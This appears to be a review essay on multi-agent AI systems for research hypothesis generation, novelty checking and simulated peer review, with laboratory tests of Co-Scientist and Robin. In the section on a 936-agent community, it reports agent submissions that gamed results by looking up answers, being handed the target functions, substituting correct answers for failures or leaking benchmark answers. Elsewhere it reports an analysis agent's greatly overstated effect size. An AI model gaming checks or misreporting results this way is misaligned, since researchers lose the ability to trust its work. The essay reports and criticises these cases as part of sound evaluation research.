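In studies of research idea generation, teams of agents usually score higher, but the studies often compare them with other systems instead of with the same model on an equal budget. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that VirSci's team scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for the single-agent AI Scientist. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), a team that planned repeated literature searches placed 18.4% of its ideas in the top group of a pairwise tournament, compared with 2.6% for NOVA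 and 1.3% for AI-Researcher, two earlier systems. The new system's search method could explain this gap as easily as its team structure.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, provide a more detailed case for discussion among reviewers. Their system, RoundtableReview, guides the revision of papers written by AI. Six reviewing agents and a chair all run on GLM-5.2, and the process has four steps:

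1. Each reviewing agent writes up to three comments. It has its own checklist and its own source to search, such as survey papers, patents or code repositories.
2. The agents assess one another's comments. The system drops any comment that at least three of the other five oppose, and the authors of the rest can revise or withdraw them.
3. The agents vote, with more weight for some roles than others.
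4. The chair merges the surviving comments into three to six recommendations.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested this on 40 papers in October 2026. Two systems, ARIS (running on Claude Sonnet 4.6) and PaperOrchestra (running on Gemini 3.1 Pro), wrote a draft of each paper and revised it once using the reviews. Three AI judges preferred the revised version to the draft in 87.5% to 97.5% of cases. They preferred revisions guided by a single GLM-5.2 reviewer or by the review component of AI Scientist v2 less often.

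The judges also compared the revised papers with each other, which is a more direct test. RoundtableReview beat AI Scientist v2's reviewer with both writing systems and all three judges. It did not clearly beat the single GLM-5.2 reviewer, which runs on the same model:

| Writing system | AI judge | Single reviewer's version better | Tie | RoundtableReview's version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
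| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8 Max | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8 Max | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

Averaged over all six rows, the single reviewer won 41% of the time and RoundtableReview 39%.

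RoundtableReview used more computation than the single reviewer, probably many times more. If each step takes one call per agent and revising comments is a separate call, it makes about 25 calls per paper, and the searches add more text to read. The study's cost figure, about $2,000, covers all the experiments and evaluations together. Both systems used the same model, and the AI judges rated RoundtableReview only equal to the single reviewer.

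Human raters were more favourable to RoundtableReview. One PhD researcher and two graduate students compared revised versions of six papers without knowing which reviewer had guided the revisions. For papers written by ARIS, they preferred RoundtableReview's version to the single reviewer's in 14 of 18 judgments. This is the reverse of Havranek and Irsova's result, where an AI judge favoured the more elaborate system and people favoured the single pass. But the sample is tiny, and the raters agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.087 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa tends to be low when most judgments go the same way, though, so the raters may have been more consistent than that figure suggests.

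RoundtableReview achieved its results with about four comments per paper, compared with 15 to 18 from the single reviewer. A short list is useful to anyone who has to act on it. The system still produced only about four and a half comments when Zhou, Wu and colleagues removed the discussion, probably because the chair's instructions limit the number. Removing the discussion generally lowered the quality of the revised papers, but the size of the effect depended on the writing system. Asking a single GLM-5.2 reviewer for only its five most important comments would be an easy way to find out how much of the benefit comes from the limit alone.

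## How novel the hypotheses are

Novelty is how far a hypothesis differs from what has already been published. It needs separate evidence because a hypothesis can be clear, testable and true and still waste a laboratory's time if another group has already tested it. Novelty is also separate from diversity, since a system's hypotheses can differ widely from one another and all be in textbooks, or be new but nearly identical.

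### New compared with what

An idea may be new to the person reading it, new compared with the articles a search retrieved, or new compared with everything ever published. A laboratory can be sure it isn't repeating someone's published work only if the idea meets the last standard. Nobody can check that fully, so in practice evaluators use the other two.

A microbiologist who knows about antibiotic pumps but not about light might think the blue-light hypothesis is original. A search for "blue light" and "pump" might also miss the earlier paper if it called the effect "photoinduced efflux". Gaps like these can only make an idea look newer than it is. A judge makes the opposite mistake by overestimating how much a related article overlaps with the hypothesis.

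| Measure | What it compares the idea with | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | What the expert remembers or looks up | Experts miss work outside their specialty and disagree with each other |
| Distance between texts | A chosen collection of articles | New wording makes an old idea look distant, and shared wording hides a new mechanism |
| Search for earlier work | Whatever the search finds | The search misses articles that use other terms or are not in the database |
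| AI judge | Its training data and any articles supplied | The judge passes a reworded copy, or rejects an idea for partial overlap |

Errors in automated novelty assessments can be large. When Byun and colleagues edited hypotheses to give them a new first cause, embeddings usually failed to detect the change. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent rated already published ideas as very likely novel until it could search.

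Most ideas are only partly new. In the ALS example, the buildup of TDP-43 was already known, but the proposed trigger was new. A single novelty score for the whole hypothesis doesn't show which parts are new.

### The 2024 rating study

The best-known evidence that language models can produce novel ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write one research idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. All the ideas were about prompting language models, on seven topics such as factuality and bias.

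The AI system used the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it retrieved up to 120 papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and expanded the rest into proposals. The proposals competed in a Swiss tournament, which pairs entries with similar records. After five rounds, the top-ranked proposals went to the human reviewers. A third group of proposals came from the same AI system, but Si picked them by hand.

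The study controlled for writing style and topic. Everyone used the same template, the AI ideas matched the topics the human writers had chosen, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts told the AI ideas from the human ones correctly half the time. 79 researchers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 298 reviews and scored each idea from 1 to 10.

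| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty advantage of the AI ideas was moderate in size, and it was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. If the scores follow bell curves, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time.

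The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system submitted its highest-ranked ideas from a large pool, so the study compared selected AI ideas with roughly typical human ones. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer. Reviewers often disagreed, too. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and had each half sort ideas into strong and weak, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

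The system also repeated itself, even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to write something different. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct by an embedding measure. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling as the system wrote more, so generating more would mostly have produced duplicates.

This system had a tournament but no critique rounds, so its novelty scores are evidence about generating many ideas and selecting some, not reviewing and revising them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

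Later work has made the novelty of models' ideas look less impressive. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out both human and model ideas, and the human ideas did better on many measures. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports further results from the survey by Bao and colleagues, which covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models without extended reasoning produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, whereas human scientists propose them more freely.

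### Looking for the source

A reviewer may rate an idea as novel because they don't know where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore told 13 experts to assume that a document was copied and to look for the original.

The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents: 36 new proposals generated with the code from the 2024 rating study, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by *The AI Scientist*. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources whether they agreed.

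Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where the source authors could not be reached. Only two documents received a score of 1.

Confirmed copies made up five of the 14 published examples but only seven of the 36 new proposals, so the overall rate of 24% depends on the mix of the two. With only 50 documents, the margin of error runs from about 14% to 37%. The true rate could be higher because the experts had limited time to search, or lower because people told to expect copying may see it too readily. In four cases, source authors lowered the score by two or more points. Most importantly, the experts did not search for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Some human ideas are unoriginal too, so the 24% doesn't show that AI ideas are less original.

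Reviewers in Si and colleagues' earlier study had rated one of the copied documents without noticing the overlap. The document proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which matched the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the other steps matched as well. That paper's authors confirmed the overlap.

Those reviewers took care, spending an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. But they also had to judge excitement, feasibility and likely effectiveness. A reviewer scoring novelty can stop when nothing familiar comes to mind, whereas finding an idea's source requires translating it into other terms and continuing to search. Stopping early is especially unreliable here because the ideas are described in new vocabulary.

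Automatic detectors had the same difficulty. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested whether two models could identify them as copies.

| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Only what it learned in training | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search of the literature | 51.3% | 68.5% |

GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the copies. Both models identified most copies when given the source, so the main problem was finding it. If they identified copies just as reliably when they found the source themselves, Claude's search must have found it about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. On a smaller set of 36, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the scientific search system OpenScholar caught none.

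Even these figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, since a deliberate copy of one paper is easier to trace than an idea assembled from several. The novelty check in Si and colleagues' system removed only about 1% of proposals.

### Whether AI systems can recognise a new idea

A novelty check can fail by letting copies through or by rejecting new ideas. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured both errors in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (October 2026). They rewrote 95 recent machine-learning papers as proposals, with four levels of disguise, and gave each check the proposal and a pool of up to 20 related papers. The check should have rejected the proposal when the pool contained the original paper and passed it when they took the original out.

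Another test started with 3,000 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from papers published in 2025. The 400 ideas chosen for it each contained at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers. A good check should accept these ideas. Every check that needed a language model used Sonnet 4.6.

| Check | Rejected disguised copies | Rejected them with the original removed | Rejected ideas published later |
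|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' system | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent and AI Scientist v2 do not normally classify hypotheses as novel or not novel, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues set the rule for doing so. AutoResearchClaw compares words without using a language model, so it misses existing ideas that are disguised by different wording.

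The novelty check from Si and colleagues' system removed 1% of proposals in its original use but rejected nearly all of them here. The newer model may be stricter, and the pools here consisted of closely related papers, so the check could always find a similar one. A check's error rates can therefore vary greatly with the model and the papers used for comparison.

ClaimNov is the method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose. It splits a proposal into between one and four claims, finds the closest earlier claims and rates how fully each covers the new one, from 0 to 1. With these ratings sorted from highest to lowest as *e₁, e₂, …, eₖ*, the novelty of a claim is

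*ν = 1 − (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)*

The closest match counts for about half of the total, so a claim that one earlier paper covers completely still gets a novelty of about 0.5 if the other nine papers are unrelated. ClaimNov gives a stronger model the list of matches and lets it decide, rather than relying on that number. The model rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas when it had this list, but 11.8% when it saw only the abstracts of similar papers.

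In another test, one established contribution was added to each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov passed 91 and CoI-Agent 76, which supports judging claims separately. ClaimNov was much worse at identifying the earlier work. In only 21% of 160 proposals where a conference reviewer had disputed a contribution, its top match was the paper the reviewer had named. Picking the paper whose embedding was closest to the whole proposal found the named paper in 37%.

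Several choices make the main test easier than real use. The original was always in a set of at most 20 papers, so the checks did not have to search the whole literature for it, which was the harder step for Gupta and Pruthi's detectors. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the ideas that it later judged. An idea counted as later published if a language model matched just one of its contributions to a later paper. Still, the results show that a current model can recognise a reworded copy with few false alarms once it has the right paper.

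*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) set models a different task, which was to assess the novelty claims in the introduction of a conference paper. Each model wrote an assessment divided into positive, neutral and negative points. The study compared these assessments with what human reviewers had written about 1,684 papers from 2023. It tested 19 models, 11 of them general and eight trained on peer reviews.

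All the coverage scores were low. The highest was 0.27, from a specialised model called SEA-E, which matched about a quarter of the human reviewers' points. Without examples or retrieved articles, GPT-4o scored 0.23 and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.16.

The benchmark's "correctness" score compares the mix of positive, neutral and negative points. If *pᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the shares of each kind in the model's and the humans' assessments, it is

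*1 − ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − tᵢ|*

A model whose points are 80% positive and 20% neutral would score 0.8 against reviewers whose points are 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative. The score compares only these proportions, so a model could score 1 while praising the wrong contributions. GPT-4o scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.48. On "relevance", which measures how closely an assessment follows the paper's own description, human reviewers scored 2.79 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 3.70, so repeating the paper's claims seems to raise relevance scores.

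In NovBench, four evaluators agreed with the automatic measures in 78% of comparisons between two models' assessments. But the models had to judge novelty from the authors' own claims, and were given retrieved articles only in some conditions. NovBench is therefore a better measure of how closely a model's comments resemble a reviewer's than of whether the model can tell that an idea is new.

### Four roles and a five-point scale

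In *NoveltyScope*, Tian and Liang (October 2026) tested whether several agents judge novelty better than one. Their system extracts up to two contributions from a paper and compares them with related papers it finds in a local collection. A Prosecutor then argues that the paper is not new, and a Defender argues that it is. A Judge gives a score from 1 to 5, which a Critic can send back once.

The test used 50 papers, ten at each level of novelty according to expert conference reviews. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' on average. The rows for random guessing and for always answering 3 are calculated from the test's design.

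| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text similarity | 1.68 |
| Random guessing | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single model | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four roles | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, single model | 1.22 |
| Always answering 3 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, four roles | 1.16 |

Both models did better with four roles than with one. But a program that answered 3 every time would have beaten every method except Qwen with four roles, which beat it by only 0.04 points. Text similarity did worse than random guessing. Average error is a poor measure here because a method can keep it low by giving scores near the middle. A measure of ranking, such as the AUC, would show whether the scores carry any information.

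The gain from the extra roles is also uncertain. The single model's instructions favoured a score of 3 when the evidence was mixed, while the Judge's instructions discouraged using 3 as a default. Tian and Liang acknowledge that they cannot attribute the improvement to the number of agents because of these differences, and they report no margins of error.

### A community of 936 agents

The largest test of agents reviewing one another ran for twelve weeks, from mid-August to November 2026. The studies ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research, according to Blizovsky (2026) in *936 AI agents ran their own scientific community for three months*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published the results on 19 November as *A Society of AI Scientists*. The figures below come from *A Society of 936 AI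 Scientists*, Maier's (2026) account of that paper.

The agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People in 35 laboratories set up the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents therefore had a lot of freedom in how they worked but less in choosing topics, which matters when judging how novel their results are.

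Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models score 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, without showing the models who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance, while the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

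AI judges tend to give similar scores, so a gap of 0.39 could understate the real difference. The second comparison used more concrete criteria and covered continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| | Agents' studies (125) | Human papers (166) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

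In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution. Part of the gap between these studies and the human papers is due to selection, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, and the agents' studies had not been selected this way. Most of the agents' experiments also used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Even so, selection alone cannot easily explain a difference of 70 percentage points.

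The agents were much better at finding mistakes, provided they looked beyond the text. Their journal's reviewers normally read only the manuscripts. In one test, these reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection therefore gave almost no indication of whether the flaw was still undisclosed.

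While the review panel was not working, the agent acting as editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

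Another agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms marked as major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 marked as minor. Criticisms marked as major therefore overturned conclusions more often, but only running the code could show which ones did. A system that reviews untested hypotheses has no code or data for testing criticisms, so its reviewing agents are closer to the text-only panel.

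### Whether review raises or lowers novelty

Simulated peer review could raise novelty by removing ideas that are already known. How much it helps depends on both error rates in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' test, one for disguised papers and one for later-published ideas. If 24 of 100 ideas were copies, as in Gupta and Pruthi's sample, the three checks below would leave very different collections at those error rates.

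| Check | Copies left | New ideas left |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 19 | 76 |
| AI Scientist | 0 | 37 |
| CoI-Agent | 1 | 73 |

AI Scientist's check would remove all the copies from a collection, but also half of the new ideas. Filtering also can't make any idea newer. For that, the reviewing agent has to point out which parts are already known so that the proposing agent can change them.

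Review could also lower novelty by rewarding safe ideas. Whether it does depends on how much the judge values plausibility and on whether novel ideas look less plausible. Suppose a judge's score is an idea's novelty plus *w* times its plausibility, both measured on scales with the same spread, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two. If they follow bell curves, keeping the top-scoring ideas raises average novelty when

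*1 + wρ > 0*

and lowers it when the left side is negative. A judge that weights plausibility twice as heavily as novelty would therefore reduce novelty only if the correlation were below −0.5.

In Si and colleagues' study, human ratings of novelty correlated at −0.07 with feasibility and +0.36 with expected effectiveness. Selecting the ideas that seemed most likely to work would therefore have slightly raised the average novelty rating. But a reviewer who likes an idea may score it highly on everything, which would push that correlation up. The ideas were also about prompting, so they were easy to try. In fields where a failed experiment wastes a year, novel ideas may look much riskier.

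The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey valued probability over novelty. Evans reports that a small model trained on their ratings predicted scientists' judgments up to 27% better than leading models. Using such a model to judge a tournament would bring the choices closer to those of working scientists, and would probably also favor safer hypotheses over more novel ones.

The evidence from systems that select or revise ideas is mixed. Pairwise comparison favoured less novel topics in *From Replication to Redesign*, and revision in HLER improved clarity much more than novelty. However, when Si personally chose ideas from the same pool instead of using the AI ranking, the overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34 and novelty did not fall. Only 17 of the 49 ideas appeared in both groups, so the choice of judge made a real difference, though Si's selection reflects one person's taste.

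Ahmad and colleagues' controlled trials come closer to isolating a harmful effect. When agents could see one another's scores, they clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Maier describes this as a result of showing the scores, so it is relevant to systems that feed rankings back to the agents that propose hypotheses, as Co-Scientist does through its Evolution and Meta-review agents. A system could still use scores to choose its final list while hiding them from the agents that write new hypotheses.

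These comparisons test who selects the ideas, whether agents see scores, or how accurately a check rejects known work, but none isolates the effect of a full critique round on novelty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues put a check inside the generation loop only in a small pilot, which measured rejections and costs. They left the check's effect on the final ideas to future work. Measuring the effect of a full critique round would take two sets of hypotheses from the same model, with the same search tools and budget, one with review and one without. Experts who did not know which set was which would then have to search for the source of every hypothesis, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did.

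## What happened when the hypotheses were tested

Most laboratory tests of hypotheses that agents have reviewed or ranked come from two systems, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse. *Nature* published the papers describing them on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The systems are older, with Co-Scientist running on Gemini 2.0 and Robin on two models from early 2025.

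### Leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. In the first run, experts chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in culture.

The system's ranking and the experts' judgement both helped select those five drugs, and the result can't show how much each contributed. If 15 of the 30 candidates were effective, a random choice of five would include three or more effective drugs half the time. If only six were effective, that would happen about 4% of the time, and the experts' judgement would explain most of the result. Testing some of the 25 drugs the experts didn't choose would help to separate the two contributions.

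Some candidates were also not new to the field. Doctors had already tried binimetinib, one of the proposed drugs, in leukaemia patients. This proposal suggests that the system can find sensible candidates, but a specialist could have found the drug by reading about past trials.

In a second run, the experts chose three drugs, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The KIRA6 proposal had been criticised in review for relying on one cell line. In the most sensitive leukaemia line, 10 nanomolar (nM) of KIRA6 halved cell survival, compared with 180 nM in the non-cancer control cells. This 18-fold difference is promising because a dose could harm the cancer while sparing other cells.

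Two other leukaemia lines, however, were less sensitive than the non-cancer control cells. Any dose high enough to halve their survival would do even more damage to the control cells. KIRA6 might suit one genetic type of leukaemia, or the sensitive line might be unusual in a way not seen in patients. The reviewing agent was right to ask for more cell lines, although a reviewer could give that advice about almost any drug proposal.

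The leukaemia work also included seven drug combinations. Combinations need a stricter test than single drugs, because a pair can look effective when only one of the drugs is. If one drug kills 40% of cells and another kills 30%, the pair should kill 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) even if neither affects how the other works. Only a larger effect would suggest that the drugs reinforce each other.

All of this evidence comes from cells in a dish. Nature Asia describes the suggested treatments as potentially beneficial in cell-line experiments and notes that the researchers still want rigorous preclinical and clinical tests.

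### Liver scarring and bacterial gene transfer

In a second project, Co-Scientist proposed three molecular targets for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Researchers tested drugs against these targets in organoids, small clusters of human cells that imitate some features of an organ. Drugs for two of the three targets worked in the organoids.

Organoids resemble a liver more closely than a single layer of identical cells does, but they lack a blood supply and most of the immune system. The third drug's failure doesn't rule out its target, since the drug may have blocked the target poorly. A success is also ambiguous, because many drugs affect several molecules.

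The third project involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces travel in the shells of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team had found, but not published, that the DNA can use tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter. Given the question and some background, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation.

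This is a good kind of test because the laboratory knew the answer and the system did not. Penadés asked Google whether the system could have seen his unpublished files, and Google said it could not. But the test covered only one question. PsyPost's headline, *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, goes too far, because the Imperial team had to do the experiments to establish that the explanation was true.

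Although the result was unpublished, Co-Scientist also had related published work to draw on. Penadés's team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and the background given to the system included that paper. The researchers had assumed that the tails came only from phages in the same bacterial cell. The remaining step was to realize that tails from outside the cell would let the DNA reach other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that everything needed had been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

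Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics criticized the fibrosis result more harshly, telling the same magazine that it was nothing new because the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

Penadés's reply is reasonable up to a point. Scientists often make discoveries by combining published facts, and his own team had missed this connection for years. But Co-Scientist had been given the 2023 paper, so the match shows only that it could take one important step from that paper, which is much easier than working out the mechanism from the literature as a whole. To find out whether the review process was needed for that step, someone would have to give a single model the same paper and question many times and count how often it took the step.

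### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin divides its work between literature agents, a data-analysis agent and human experimenters. The team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness that has few treatments. The work went through these steps:

1. A literature agent called Crow reviewed 151 papers, and Robin proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An AI judge ranked them.
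2. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs or other compounds.
3. A second literature agent, Falcon, wrote a report on the strengths and limitations of each candidate. The AI judge ranked the candidates.
4. People tested the top five, and a third agent, Finch, analysed the data.
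5. Robin used the results to propose new candidates, and people tested ten of those.

In the first round, the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring how gene activity changed in treated cells. The activity of *ABCA1* had tripled. This gene codes for a pump that removes fats from cells, and the team proposes *ABCA1* as a possible new drug target.

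The second round identified ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. According to Finch, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, a larger increase than with Y-27632. A human analysis put the increase from ripasudil at only 1.75-fold.

Both analyses found an improvement, but the agent's estimate was more than four times as large. Flow cytometry, the method used here, measures light from one cell at a time, and the analyst has to decide which readings come from single, living cells. *Robin* acknowledges that these choices vary between people and can affect the conclusions. Robin can therefore run Finch ten times and combine the results, which averages out random differences between runs but doesn't remove an error that Finch makes every time. The paper also says that Finch relies heavily on prompts from experts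 for reliable analyses.

An unreliable analysis is especially harmful in a loop, because later hypotheses depend on it. A system that overestimates one drug's effect may spend the next round looking for similar drugs.

People also made some of the experimental decisions. Robin had suggested testing whether the cells could engulf pieces of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris they normally clear, but the experimenters used fluorescent beads because those were available. Beads are a reasonable first test, but a drug might affect the uptake of beads and natural debris differently. Robin writes only outlines of experiments, so people also had to work out the detailed procedures.

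Robin's developers checked where the idea had come from. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. One paper in Robin's search had also shown that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors. The developers say Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis, and they describe this as combining insights already in the literature. The new part is therefore the proposed use of the drug, since its effect on the cells was partly known.

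The 2025 preprint reports no tests of ripasudil for dry macular degeneration in animals or patients, and Nature Asia says the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Even in cells, the team says it would need to test other doses and longer exposure to establish that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Nobody knows whether increasing phagocytosis this way would slow vision loss. Robin also generated hypotheses for ten other diseases, but the preprint reports no experimental tests of them.

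Robin is weaker evidence for critique rounds than for experimental feedback. Before the first experiment, its agents assessed and ranked the candidates but did not repeatedly rewrite them in response to criticism. The main revision came after the experimental data and moved from one ROCK inhibitor to another, which a pharmacologist who saw the first result might well have tried too.

### What happened to scores when researchers carried out the ideas

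The largest experimental comparison of AI and human research ideas comes from machine learning. Reviewers in the 2024 rating study scored AI ideas as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues then recruited researchers to carry out ideas from both groups.

Each researcher chose one or more of seven topics and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or the AI system had written it. Researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing.

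Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, spending 103 hours on average. Of these, 19 worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. Almost all of those who did not finish left for personal reasons, but one project ended because its idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished papers and code.

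The table shows the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the experiments. The effectiveness score is a prediction before the experiments and a judgement of the results afterwards.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
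| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. They ended lower on each one, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. Most became significant when every review was counted separately, but that analysis is less convincing because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about how good AI ideas are. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they turned out worse than the human ideas.

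Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for following the original idea and the same average for code quality. The researchers working on human ideas spent more time on them, 113 hours compared with 94, but those working on AI ideas knew their topics slightly better.

Chance probably exaggerated the fall in the AI ideas' scores, however. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged 5.47 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 5.13. The AI ideas that happened to go into the second study had started at 6.00, and the human ideas at 4.83. Unusually high scores tend to drop when new reviewers rate the same thing, because they are partly due to luck. Measured from the full study's averages, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.3 points and the human ideas 0.3. That difference of about 1.0 point, instead of 1.8, is still substantial.

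The scores from before and after the experiments were also only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas reviewers had found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterward. This matters for any hypothesis system that relies on expert ratings, because even careful experts were poor at predicting which projects would turn out best. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a problem with both the ideas and the judging, and notes the study's call for a loop in which experimental outcomes help improve the ideas.

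Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI ideas in 2024, and they went through a tournament but no critique, so the result doesn't show that critique rounds fail. A reviewing agent's suggestions, such as stronger baselines or a more realistic experiment, might have improved them.

### Closing the loop

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes a version of Co-Scientist that plans experiments, uses laboratory equipment and writes papers. People directed the work in materials science, shared it with the system in biology, and left it almost entirely to the system in computer science.

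In materials science, the system was used with a semi-automated reactor to look for a safer way to make an MXene, an extremely thin layered material that usually requires toxic chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the process produced a layered material similar to the target. The researchers have not yet confirmed its atomic structure, so it may be a different material. Because the process involved so much human feedback, the experiment also provides little evidence of how well the agents review their own proposals.

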